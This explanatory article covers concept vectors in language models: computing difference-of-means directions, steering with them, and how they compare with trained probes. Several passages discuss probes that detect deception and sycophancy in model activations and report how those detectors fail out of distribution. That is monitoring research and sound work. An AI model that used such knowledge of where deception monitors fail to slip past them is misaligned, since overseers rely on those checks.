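# Concept vectors: finding and steering model behaviour without training, and how they compare with trained probes and sparse autoencoders

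## What is a concept vector, and what makes it training-free?

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, that represents a concept or behaviour such as formal writing, dishonesty or refusal. The simplest way to find one is to run the model on texts that show the concept and texts that do not, average the activations over each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Researchers use the vector to score how strongly a new text shows the concept. They also add it to the activations while the model runs, which pushes the output towards the concept. Neither use changes the model's weights, which are the numbers learned during training.

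### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and appends it to the text, then the model runs again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, has 32 layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, from 2019, each list has 1,600 numbers.

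A layer does not build its list from scratch. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe the activations as a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both read the current sum and add their output to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the activation h after layer ℓ is

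h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The activation at any depth is therefore the token's starting values plus everything that earlier layers have added. This makes concept vectors easy to apply. Adding a vector at layer 12 is the same kind of operation that the model's own layers perform, and every later layer works from the altered sum.

### Concepts as directions

A list of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A concept is a direction in this space if activations on texts with the concept lie further along some fixed arrow than activations on texts without it. The arrow usually mixes all the numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is because no coordinate of the residual stream is special. One could scramble the coordinates, undo the scrambling in the weights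 that read them, and have a model that behaves identically but has quite different numbers in its activations. There is therefore little point in looking for a single number that represents formality, and one has to look for a direction instead.

The claim that models represent high-level concepts in this way is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues wrote it as a formula. If several concepts have directions W₁, W₂ and so on, and are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, then the activation is

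x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah restated the hypothesis as two properties. "Composition as addition" means the arrows of concepts that are present together add. "Intensity as scaling" means a stronger instance of a concept has a longer arrow in the same direction. Under this hypothesis, a model represents a formal letter of complaint with a formality arrow plus a complaint arrow, and a very stiff letter with a longer formality arrow.

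Such a space can hold more concepts than it has dimensions. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, only 1,600 directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues showed that small artificial networks use this property, and called the phenomenon superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, a measurement along one also picks up traces of others.

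The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, which covers all concepts, and a weak version, which covers only some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong version, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. It argues that nothing can refute the weak version, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is a concept it doesn't cover. The survey proposes testing one claim at a time, for a named model, layer, concept and dataset.

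Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much the definition of a concept matters. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello, then looked for the state of the board in its activations. Linear classifiers for black versus white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers redefined the concept as "my piece" versus "your piece", accuracy rose to 99%. The information was already in the activations, but the researchers had first looked for it using the wrong definition. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation rather than a universal law, which is enough for concept vectors. A formality vector can work even if the model represents the days of the week as a circle, but someone has to check that formality is linear in the model and layer being used.

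### Reading and writing

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. A researcher collects casual messages ("hey, can i get my money back") and formal ones ("I am writing to request a refund"). The average activation is (1, 3) for the casual messages and (4, 7) for the formal ones. Subtracting the casual average from the formal one gives (3, 4), the concept vector for formality. Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1.

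To read the concept from an activation, the researcher projects the activation onto the vector by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The casual average scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, and the formal average scores 8. A new message with the activation (3, 5) scores 5.8, slightly on the formal side of the midpoint, 5.5.

To write, or steer, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activation while the model runs:

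h → h + αv

Here v is the concept vector and α is the steering coefficient. With α = 1, the casual average (1, 3) moves to the formal average (4, 7). A larger α pushes further, and a negative α pushes towards casual text.

A vector that detects a concept in a model's activations may not steer the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues separate the claim that a concept is readable from an activation from the claim that the model's later layers use it, and only an intervention can test the second claim. The best direction for detecting a concept may also differ from the best direction for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the two differed in all six combinations of model and concept at the main layer tested.

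Researchers use two other tools for much the same jobs. A linear probe is a classifier, usually logistic regression, that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's values. Training adjusts the weights to fit labelled examples. The trained weights form a direction, which researchers can also add to activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry, or latent, has its own detector and its own direction, and researchers work out what it stands for after training.

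### Where the name comes from

The idea that subtraction can isolate a concept became famous with word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems used to represent single words. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" lies closest to the vector for "Queen", so the step from "Man" to "Woman" behaves like a gender direction. This arithmetic works less generally than its fame suggests. According to Lee and colleagues, one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

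Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied the idea to image classifiers and introduced the term "concept activation vector". They ran two sets of pictures through a network, one showing a concept such as stripes and the other chosen at random. About 30 pictures of a concept could be enough. They recorded the activations at one layer and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary. They then tested whether moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the network's "zebra" score on photographs of zebras. The share of photographs for which the score would rise measures how much stripes matter when the network classifies zebras.

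Kim and colleagues also noted that any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and accepted a concept only if its results were consistent. Subtraction has the same problem, since two random sets of text also have different averages.

Researchers began steering language models with activation differences in 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued a third prompt, "I hate you because". The model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Earlier work had run an optimisation procedure to find each vector, while this method needed only two runs of the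 model. Later that year, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one to average out noise.

The name has covered both trained directions and directions computed without training ever since. *α-TCAV* (2026) still defines a concept activation vector by training a linear classifier, and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes "concept vectors" from a trained non-linear predictor. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) computes a concept vector by taking the average activation on 20 sentences that exemplify a concept and subtracting the average on 20 that exemplify a contrasting one.

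Concept vectors for image classifiers can now be found without training too. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average activation over all pictures from the average over concept pictures, which was up to 63.6 times faster than training a classifier to find the vector. When there are as many concept pictures as other pictures, the result is exactly half the difference between the two groups' averages, so it has the same direction as that difference. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that this equivalence became apparent only after the supposedly different methods kept producing nearly identical results. Below, "concept vector" means the untrained kind unless stated otherwise.

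### What "training-free" leaves out

Computing a concept vector as a difference of means is training-free because it doesn't use gradient descent, the procedure that trains probes, SAEs and language models by making many small adjustments, each of which reduces some measure of error. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes the calculation as one that "requires no learning and is closed form", which means that one formula gives the answer directly from stored activations, with no error to reduce and nothing to adjust.

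Some papers use "training-free" more loosely. *IDEEA* (2026), for example, applies it to any steering method that leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. That would include steering with a direction from a trained probe, so the narrower meaning is more useful for comparing concept vectors with probes.

Avoiding training seems to give a concept vector only partial protection against picking up accidental features of its examples. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), which computes its direction from fifty examples, argues that the vector is protected because a trained probe can fit such features, while an average difference cannot fit anything beyond the average. No optimiser selects for these features, but averaging doesn't remove them if they differ between the two groups. If the formal messages in a dataset are also longer than the casual ones, the difference of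 means will contain length as well as formality.

A training-free vector still needs examples sorted into two groups. People can write and label them, or a model can generate them. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) prompts a model to show or suppress a trait, labels each answer according to the prompt that produced it, and uses another language model to filter out answers that are incoherent or don't fit their label. Such a pipeline still relies on supervision, which comes from the prompts and the filtering model.

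Using a concept vector also requires choosing a layer, a token position and, for steering, a coefficient. Bajwa and Poesio searched all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three behaviours. The best layer for reading was 12 for deception, 20 for high-stakes situations and 19 for sycophancy, which is deferring to a user's mistaken belief. The best layers for steering were 11–15 for deception but 6–10 for the other two, well before their best reading layers. The best token position also varied. For sycophancy it was the last token, because the paired replies were nearly identical up to their final word, and averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference. Large positive or negative coefficients often made the model's text incoherent. Turner and colleagues also had to tune the layer and the coefficient. Each setting is chosen by a small search guided by results on examples, so a training-free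 vector can still end up fitted to its data, though with far fewer adjustable parts than a probe.

### Scoring a detector

The usual measure of how well a concept vector or probe works as a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Three formal and three casual messages make nine formal-casual pairs, and if the formal message scores higher in eight of them, the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC suits concept vectors because it depends only on the order of the scores. A concept vector's raw projections have no natural zero, so a measure such as accuracy would depend on the chosen cutoff between "formal" and "casual".

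The choice of test data can matter more than the choice of measure. A detector may do well on held-out examples because they share incidental features with the examples used to build it, so researchers also test it out of distribution, on data of a different kind. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception directions from pairs in which the assistant's words were identical but its instructions told it to be honest in one case and deceptive in the other. On held-out pairs, the difference of means averaged over tokens had an AUROC of 1.000. It still reached 0.992 on a second dataset, where again only the background instructions separated honest from deceptive cases. On a third, where a character with a motive to lie gave either an honest or a deceptive answer, none of the five detectors they tried, trained or untrained, scored above 0.706. The scores of their high-stakes detectors fell by 0.20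 to 0.28 when they switched from synthetic prompts to real conversations.

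## How is a concept vector computed from activations?

The difference of means is short enough to work out by hand. A researcher runs the model on positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which do not, and stores each text's activation at one layer and one token, often the last. The concept vector is then

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

One run produces activations at every layer, so researchers usually compute a vector for each layer and choose between them afterwards.

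Suppose that a model's activations had only three numbers, and that four messages produced these activations at one layer:

| Message | Group | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I am writing to request a refund for my order" | formal | (3, 1, 4) |
| "Please find attached my application for the advertised position" | formal | (5, 3, 4) |
| "refund pls" | casual | (2, 0, 1) |
| "hey heres my application for the job" | casual | (4, 0, 3) |

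The formal average is (4, 2, 4) and the casual average is (3, 0, 2), so v = (1, 2, 2). The first number in each message's activations mostly reflects the topic, since it is higher for the job applications than for the refund requests. Each group contains one message on each topic, so the difference between topics cancels in the subtraction.

The last step is to normalise the vector. Its length is √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3, and dividing by 3 gives (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The formal messages score 4.33 and 6.33 when projected onto this direction, and the casual ones score 1.33 and 3.33, so both formal messages score higher than both casual ones.

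Normalising doesn't change the ranking, but moving the casual average to the formal average now takes a steering coefficient of 3 instead of 1. The right coefficient also depends on the model. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) scales all its vectors to length 1, and uses coefficients of 0.55 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B but 15 to 21 in Qwen2.5-32B.

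### One pair, hundreds of pairs or one word

The smallest version uses a single pair of prompts. Turner and colleagues' activation addition, with its "Love" and "Hate" prompts, computes

v = h(positive prompt) − h(negative prompt)

where h is the activation at the chosen layer. This assumes that the two prompts differ only in the concept. "Love" and "Hate" also differ in spelling, frequency and the phrases they usually appear in, and with one pair nothing averages these differences out.

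Contrastive activation addition, the method that Panickssery and colleagues applied to Llama 2, averages over hundreds of pairs:

v = (1/n) × sum of [h(positive prompt i) − h(negative prompt i)]

This equals the difference of means, because when every positive example has its own negative one, the average of the differences is the difference of the averages. In the original method, both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the alternative, and the researchers read the activation at that letter. If the answer that shows the behaviour were always A, the vector would also contain the difference between "A" and "B", so its letter has to vary from pair to pair. The method assumes that choosing an answer that describes a behaviour involves the same direction as behaving that way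 in ordinary text.

The pairs can take forms other than multiple-choice questions. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) made a vector for answering in German by pairing German questions and answers with their English counterparts and taking the activations at the second-to-last token of each.

For a concept that a word can name, such as bread or justice, it is hard to say what the opposite would be. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a recipe from earlier work that compares the concept with many others instead. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {concept}", recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts:

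v = h(concept) − mean of h(other concept) over 100 others

Subtracting the average over the other concepts removes what the prompts have in common, such as being a request for information. But with only one positive example, the vector also includes any differences between this word and the average word that are unrelated to the concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers, to test whether the model could report that a concept had been added to its activations. The model most often reported and correctly named the concept when the researchers added the vector at layer 37 with a coefficient of 4. The direction along which the 500 vectors varied most accounted for 18.4% of their variance. It ran roughly from words like "confused" and "ambiguous" to words like "facts" and "knowledge", so a vector for one of these concepts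 probably also reflects how factual or vague the concept is.

### Principal components instead of averages

Zou and colleagues' *Representation Engineering* (2023) popularised another way to combine pairs. As Akar describes it, the method computes the difference d within each pair and takes the first principal component of these differences, meaning the single direction that accounts for most of their variation. In its simplest form, this is the direction u of length 1 that maximises

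(u · d₁)² + (u · d₂)² + … + (u · dₙ)²

Reversing u leaves every squared term unchanged, so the calculation doesn't determine whether u points towards formal or casual. Someone has to choose the sign afterwards using labelled examples. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) used a majority vote at each layer to choose the sign that gave higher scores to examples with the concept.

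In the example above, the refund pair differs by (1, 1, 3) and the application pair by (1, 3, 1). The direction that maximises the sum is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), the same as the normalised difference of means. Textbook principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, (1, 2, 2), from each pair. This removes what the pairs have in common and leaves (0, −1, 1) and (0, 1, −1), so the first component is at right angles to the concept vector. If the order of one pair is reversed, so that its difference is casual minus formal, the subtraction no longer removes the shared part. Two implementations both called "PCA" can therefore find quite different directions.

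Ribeiro and colleagues explain that a principal component keeps only the strongest pattern in the differences, so it loses the concept if something else, such as length or formatting, varies more. A difference of means still captures the concept but mixes it with everything else that differs on average. The choice between them often matters little in practice. When Davarmanesh and colleagues compared the two as steering methods on 512 concepts, their average success rates differed by at most about one percentage point for every way of choosing tokens tested.

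### Choosing the examples

The four messages above have the length problem mentioned earlier, since both formal messages are longer than both casual ones. Suppose the third number in each activation tracks length and has nothing to do with formality. Then the concept vector is really the sum of two parts:

(1, 2, 2) = (1, 2, 0) for formality + (0, 0, 2) for length

A long, rambling casual message with the activation (3, 0, 6) now scores 5, which is more than the formal refund request. Adding a thousand more messages with the same flaw would only make the estimate of the wrong vector more precise. The researcher has to remove the difference from the data, for instance by writing casual messages as long as the formal ones. (Some researchers instead try to filter unwanted features out of the finished vector with a sparse autoencoder.)

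Matched pairs are meant to prevent this. The formula is the same, but content that both members of a pair share cancels exactly instead of only on average, so fewer examples are needed. Suppose activations have 1,600 numbers, each varying between texts with a standard deviation of 1, and the concept shifts the average activation by a vector of length 10. With n examples in each group, the squared length of the error in v is about 1,600 × 2/n. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions (1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles) is then about 0.62 with 20 examples per group, 0.93 with 200 and 0.99 with 2,000. If nine-tenths of the variance comes from content that paired texts share, 20 matched pairs do as well as 200 unmatched examples per group. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so these numbers only illustrate the trend.

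Closely matched pairs do not guarantee a better vector. Ribeiro and colleagues looked for a direction that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. Earlier work had paired the standard solution to a programming task with a model's failed attempt, but such programs often differ in much more than correctness. In one pair, the correct program adds up a list in a single expression, while the incorrect one uses a loop and different variable names. Ribeiro and colleagues instead made each incorrect program by introducing one small bug into a correct one, for example by changing "equals" to "does not equal". This did not improve the direction. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the direction distinguished the new pairs with high accuracy, but this did not carry over to ranking the benchmark's own candidate solutions. One possible reason is that programs with a single altered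 symbol are an unusual kind of incorrect program, so the pairs isolated a narrower concept than the researchers wanted.

Artificial pairs worked much better in a case analysed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026). The AI model GPT-6 Astra was trying to improve the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which tended to get stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and used them to find a direction for looping. This direction was substantially more effective than one built from Qwen's real outputs. Artificial examples may have suited repetition better than program correctness because repetition is easy to write into a short text without changing much else.

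The prompt around each example is also part of the contrast. Ribeiro and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt: a neutral one containing only the task and the program, one asking the model to consider how correct the program is, and one telling it to write either a correct or an incorrect program. The third kind can help build a vector but is useless for testing one, because the instruction already contains the answer. Persona vectors, which represent character traits, also start from opposing instructions. Such instructions easily produce a strong contrast, but the vector may represent being told to do something as well as doing it.

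### Choosing the token and layer

A text of 50 tokens has 50 activations at each layer, and a concept may be much clearer in some than in others. The last token's activation is a common choice because attention can bring it information from all the earlier tokens. The main alternative is to average over the tokens of a reply, which suits a concept that is present throughout. Neither is reliably better, and in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments the better choice differed between the two benchmarks.

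Davarmanesh and colleagues showed how large the effect can be, even among tokens that sit side by side at the end of a prompt. Their 512 concepts fell into five classes: fears, places that someone loves, personas, experts in various fields, and moods. For each concept, they took 400 prompts that asked for an opinion on a general statement, and added an instruction to half of them, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." In Llama-3.1-8B, every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the assistant's reply: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The researchers computed vectors from each token in turn and steered the model with them. They then asked it five questions per concept, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the concept. The results for the difference of means were:

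| Token read | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening marker | 72.5% | 72.3% | 39.0% | 9.2% | 53.9% | 49.4% |
| "assistant" | 6.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 80.8% | 24.3% |
| Closing marker | 5.9% | 15.4% | 48.9% | 43.1% | 97.1% | 42.1% |
| Line break | 6.7% | 24.2% | 27.4% | 43.7% | 97.8% | 40.0% |
| Chosen by attention | 75.6% | 77.3% | 60.2% | 61.0% | 97.8% | 74.4% |

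Vectors read from the line break, the last token of the prompt, steer moods easily but succeed for fears only 6.7% of the time. Reading the token three places earlier raises the success rate for fears to 72.5%, so someone who read only the line break would wrongly conclude that the model had no usable direction for fears. The absolute rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted the best result over several steering coefficients for each question, but they did this for every token.

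The last row comes from a rule that chooses a token separately at each layer. In a transformer, attention assigns weights to the tokens that each token draws information from. For each of the four final tokens, the researchers added up the weights on the tokens of the added instruction. They then chose the token with the highest total in any prompt:

chosen token = the t that maximises, over all prompts, the sum of t's attention to the instruction

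This rule is based on the idea that a token which draws heavily on the instruction should also carry more of the concept. It requires no training, since the model computes the attention weights anyway. However, a specific stretch of text in each prompt must introduce the concept, so the rule cannot be applied directly to, for example, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. Averaging the totals over prompts instead of taking the highest lowered the success rate from 74.4% to 66.3%.

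Davarmanesh and colleagues' headline result, a success rate of about 95%, includes a trained step. An instruction to act afraid of snakes matters more when the question is about fear than when it is about the colour of the sky, but a difference of means weights both prompts equally. The researchers therefore labelled each prompt with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction, and trained a model to predict this label from the activation. Their best version used a recursive feature machine, which alternates between fitting a predictor and finding the directions to which the predictor is most sensitive. Better token choice alone raised the difference of means, which needs no training, from 49.4%, its best result with a fixed token, to 74.4%. The recursive feature machine reached 78.2% with ordinary yes-or-no labels and 94.8% with attention labels.

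Inference-time intervention, an older method, combines training and averaging in a different way. As Akar describes it, the method trains a linear probe on each attention head (one of the separate units that make up a layer's attention part) to find the heads that best separate true answers from false ones. It then steers those heads, using a difference of means as the direction.

Researchers usually choose a layer with a sweep, in which they compute a vector at every layer, score each one and keep the best. Scoring them on the final test data would favour layers that did well by chance. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this by splitting their programming tasks into three sets, one to compute the vectors, one to choose the layer and one to measure accuracy. Attention can also narrow the search. In Llama-3.1-8B, Davarmanesh and colleagues found that attention to the instruction was generally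 most significant in layers 5–20 and close to absent in the first and last few. The larger models showed different patterns, so a layer that works in one model is only a starting point for another.

### Vectors from the vocabulary

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which computes a vector for a word by working backwards from the model's output, without any written examples of the concept. A transformer multiplies its final activation by a fixed matrix, W_U, which has one row per token, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Leaving aside a rescaling step, moving the final activation along the "bread" row raises the score of "bread". The next step is to find the direction at an earlier layer that has the same effect.

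A small change to an activation at layer ℓ passes through the later layers and changes the final activation. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one entry for how strongly each number at layer ℓ affects each number at the end. The effects depend on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 prompts, including effects on later tokens as well as on the same one:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, same or later token) / ∂h(ℓ, token)

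The vector for a token is its row in the product W_U J(ℓ). Suppose each activation has two numbers and the "bread" row of W_U is (0, 1), so only the second number of the final activation matters for "bread". If raising the first number at layer ℓ by 1 raises the final activation's second number by 2 on average, and raising the second number at layer ℓ by 1 raises it by 1 on average, the vector for "bread" is (2, 1).

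This calculation uses gradients to measure how sensitive the model is, but it adjusts nothing by gradient descent, so it is training-free in the sense used here. It assumes that the average effect of a small change is a good guide to the effect of a large one in a particular text. In its basic form, it works only for concepts that a single token can name, and its results are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

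These vectors work well for making a model more likely to produce a word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested them in 19 language models. In 18 of the models, adding a word's vector about halfway through the model made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of words. Qwen3-8B reached only 52% at that depth, but 98.7% when the vector was added about three-quarters of the way through.

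Gurnee and colleagues also used the Jacobian lens to examine "one word minus 100 others" concept vectors. They split each vector into a part built from 16 Jacobian-lens vectors, which accounted for a median of only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped the activations' component for the chosen item with that for another. When they swapped along the lens-vector part, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped along the remainder, rescaled to the same strength. Most of the concept vector therefore hardly affected which word the model would say, though it may affect other behaviour.

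In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which refines the averaging because some texts and tokens give very noisy Jacobians. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It identifies concepts in activations more reliably than the original lens, but it adds a trained step.

Behaviours are harder to capture than words. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) built steering vectors from a few tokens related to a behaviour and tested them on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. They worked very well for simple changes, such as writing everything in capital letters. For complex behaviours that a few words could not clearly express, the vectors were brittle and tended to produce hallucinations. A contrast pair avoids this limitation because two replies can show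 the difference between correcting a user's mistake and going along with it, even if no single token names that difference.

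## Why does a difference of means differ from a trained probe's direction?

The difference of means is the average change in a model's activations when a concept is present. A trained probe's direction is the weighting of the activations that best separates examples with the concept from examples without it, so it also depends on how activations vary for unrelated reasons. The two directions can differ greatly even when they come from the same large set of examples.

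### The best linear detector

Suppose that activations with and without a concept form two Gaussian clouds, meaning that each follows a bell curve in every direction, and that the clouds have the same shape but different averages. Let δ be the difference between those averages. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the activations varies within a cloud and how much each pair of numbers varies together.

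A linear detector gives an activation x the score w · x. The average scores of the two groups differ by w · δ, and the scores within each group have variance wᵀΣw. It follows that

AUROC = Φ( w · δ / √(2wᵀΣw) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The best detector has the largest gap relative to its spread. Setting the derivative of that ratio to zero shows that Σw must point the same way as δ, so, up to its length,

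w = Σ⁻¹δ

This is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. The best direction matches δ only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying δ by Σ leaves its direction unchanged. This requires variation along δ to be uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it. That holds for perfectly round clouds, but there is no reason to expect it of real activations.

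For example, suppose each activation has two numbers. The first, x₁, rises with both the formality and the length of a message, while x₂ tracks only length. The researcher has chosen formal and casual messages that are equally long on average, so the difference of means contains no length, but length still varies within each group. Let

δ = (2, 0) and Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

So x₁ has variance 2, half of it due to length, x₂ has variance 1, and the two tend to rise and fall together. The inverse of Σ is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so Σ⁻¹δ is (2, −2). This points the same way as (1, −1), so the best detector is x₁ − x₂. Although x₂ carries no information about formality on its own, subtracting it removes the effect of length from x₁. The gap between the group means stays at 2 while the variance falls from 2 to 1, which raises AUROC from about 0.84 along δ to about 0.92 along w.

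### Logistic regression and its penalty

The weighted sum in a logistic regression probe estimates the log-odds that an example with activation x has the concept. For two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance Σ and means that differ by δ, the true log-odds are δᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how Llama 2 models represent true and false statements, that logistic regression finds this direction, Σ⁻¹δ, given unlimited data.

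In practice, researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, known as ridge or L2 regularisation, and this pulls the direction back towards the difference of means. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show something similar for training time. The first step of gradient descent from zero weights points close to the difference of means, and later steps can move well away from it. The effect of a penalty is easiest to see in linear discriminant analysis, where a penalty of strength k changes the formula to

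w = (Σ + kI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix, so the penalty adds k to the variance of every number. In the example, w becomes proportional to (1 + k, −1). With no penalty this is (1, −1), and as k grows it turns towards (1, 0), the direction of δ.

### Steering along the probe's direction

To compare directions as steering vectors, Marks and Tegmark scale each one so that adding it to the average negative example gives it the same score along that direction as the average positive example. Suppose the casual messages average (0, 0), the formal ones average (2, 0), and the probe's score is x₁ − x₂. Adding (1, −1) to the average casual message raises its score from 0 to 2, which matches the average formal message. But x₁ has moved only halfway to the formal average, and x₂ has moved to −1, although both groups average 0 on x₂.

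In this example, a change in length moves both numbers together, along (1, 1). The probe's shift can therefore be written as

(1, −1) = (2, 0) − (1, 1)

which is a full step towards formality combined with a step towards a shorter message. The minus sign that cancels noise when the probe reads an activation injects a change in length when a researcher steers with it.

If θ is the angle between w and δ, a shift along w that covers the gap in the probe's score covers only cos²θ of the gap along δ. In the example θ is 45°, so the shift covers half the gap along δ. With a cosine similarity of 0.3, it would cover 9%. A larger steering coefficient can cover the rest, but it enlarges the unwanted part of the shift in proportion. The next table shows how the penalty changes both detection and steering in the example.

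| Direction | Penalty k | AUROC | Shift that covers the score gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.92 | (1, −1) |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 0.90 | (1.6, −0.8) |
| (10, −1) | 9 | 0.85 | (1.98, −0.20) |
| (1, 0), the difference of means | none | 0.84 | (2, 0) |

A moderate penalty reduces detection only slightly here and recovers most of the movement in x₁, but much of the side effect on x₂ remains. The probe's direction is therefore well defined only for a given regularisation strength.

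### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered this problem before language model researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish between a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from measurements, and a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. They imagine one sensor that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another that records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), which weights both sensors equally strongly, while the pattern is (1, 0). A surgeon who used large filter weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

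A probe's weights are a filter, and the difference of means is a pattern. Haufe and colleagues show that a filter's pattern is, up to scale, the covariance between each measurement and the filter's score. In matrix form this is Σₓw, where w is the filter and Σₓ is the covariance of the data from both groups together. In the formality example with equally large groups, Σₓ is [[3, 1], [1, 1]], and multiplying it by the filter (1, −1) gives (2, 0), the difference of means. This calculation always recovers the direction of the difference of means exactly for linear discriminant analysis, but only approximately for probes with a penalty or a different loss function.

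They also simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements from 64 sensors, in which a much stronger distractor overlapped with the signal. The weights of an unregularised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Regularisation raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76. The converted patterns reached 0.96–0.99, as did the plain covariance between each sensor and the label, which for two classes is proportional to the difference of means. All the filters had large weights in a corner of the sensor grid where there was no signal, and those weights hardly changed between datasets. A probe's weights can therefore be stable and statistically significant without showing where a concept is.

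Converting a filter into a pattern does not remove unrelated features, such as length, that differ on average between the two groups.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the two directions in image classifiers. They added artificial features to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and treated the resulting change in each image's activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, while a trained classifier was better at separating images with the feature from those without it. This result is expected from the mathematics, although defining the true direction as a difference between activations favours the difference of means.

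Pahde and colleagues then used each direction to fine-tune networks to ignore the timestamp. In VGG16, the timestamp area's share of the evidence for a prediction fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 54–60% with trained directions. In ResNet-18, it fell only from 30% to 28–29% with every method, so a more accurate direction did not always help.

### Steering when the model's own readout is unknown

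The effect of steering depends on how the model's later layers use the altered activation, which researchers rarely know. In a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, Nora Belrose argued that this uncertainty favours the difference of means. Suppose the later layers use the concept by computing a score, β · x + α, where x is the activation and the weights β are unknown. Adding a vector u of length 1 to the activation changes this score by β · u. If β were known, the best u would point along β.

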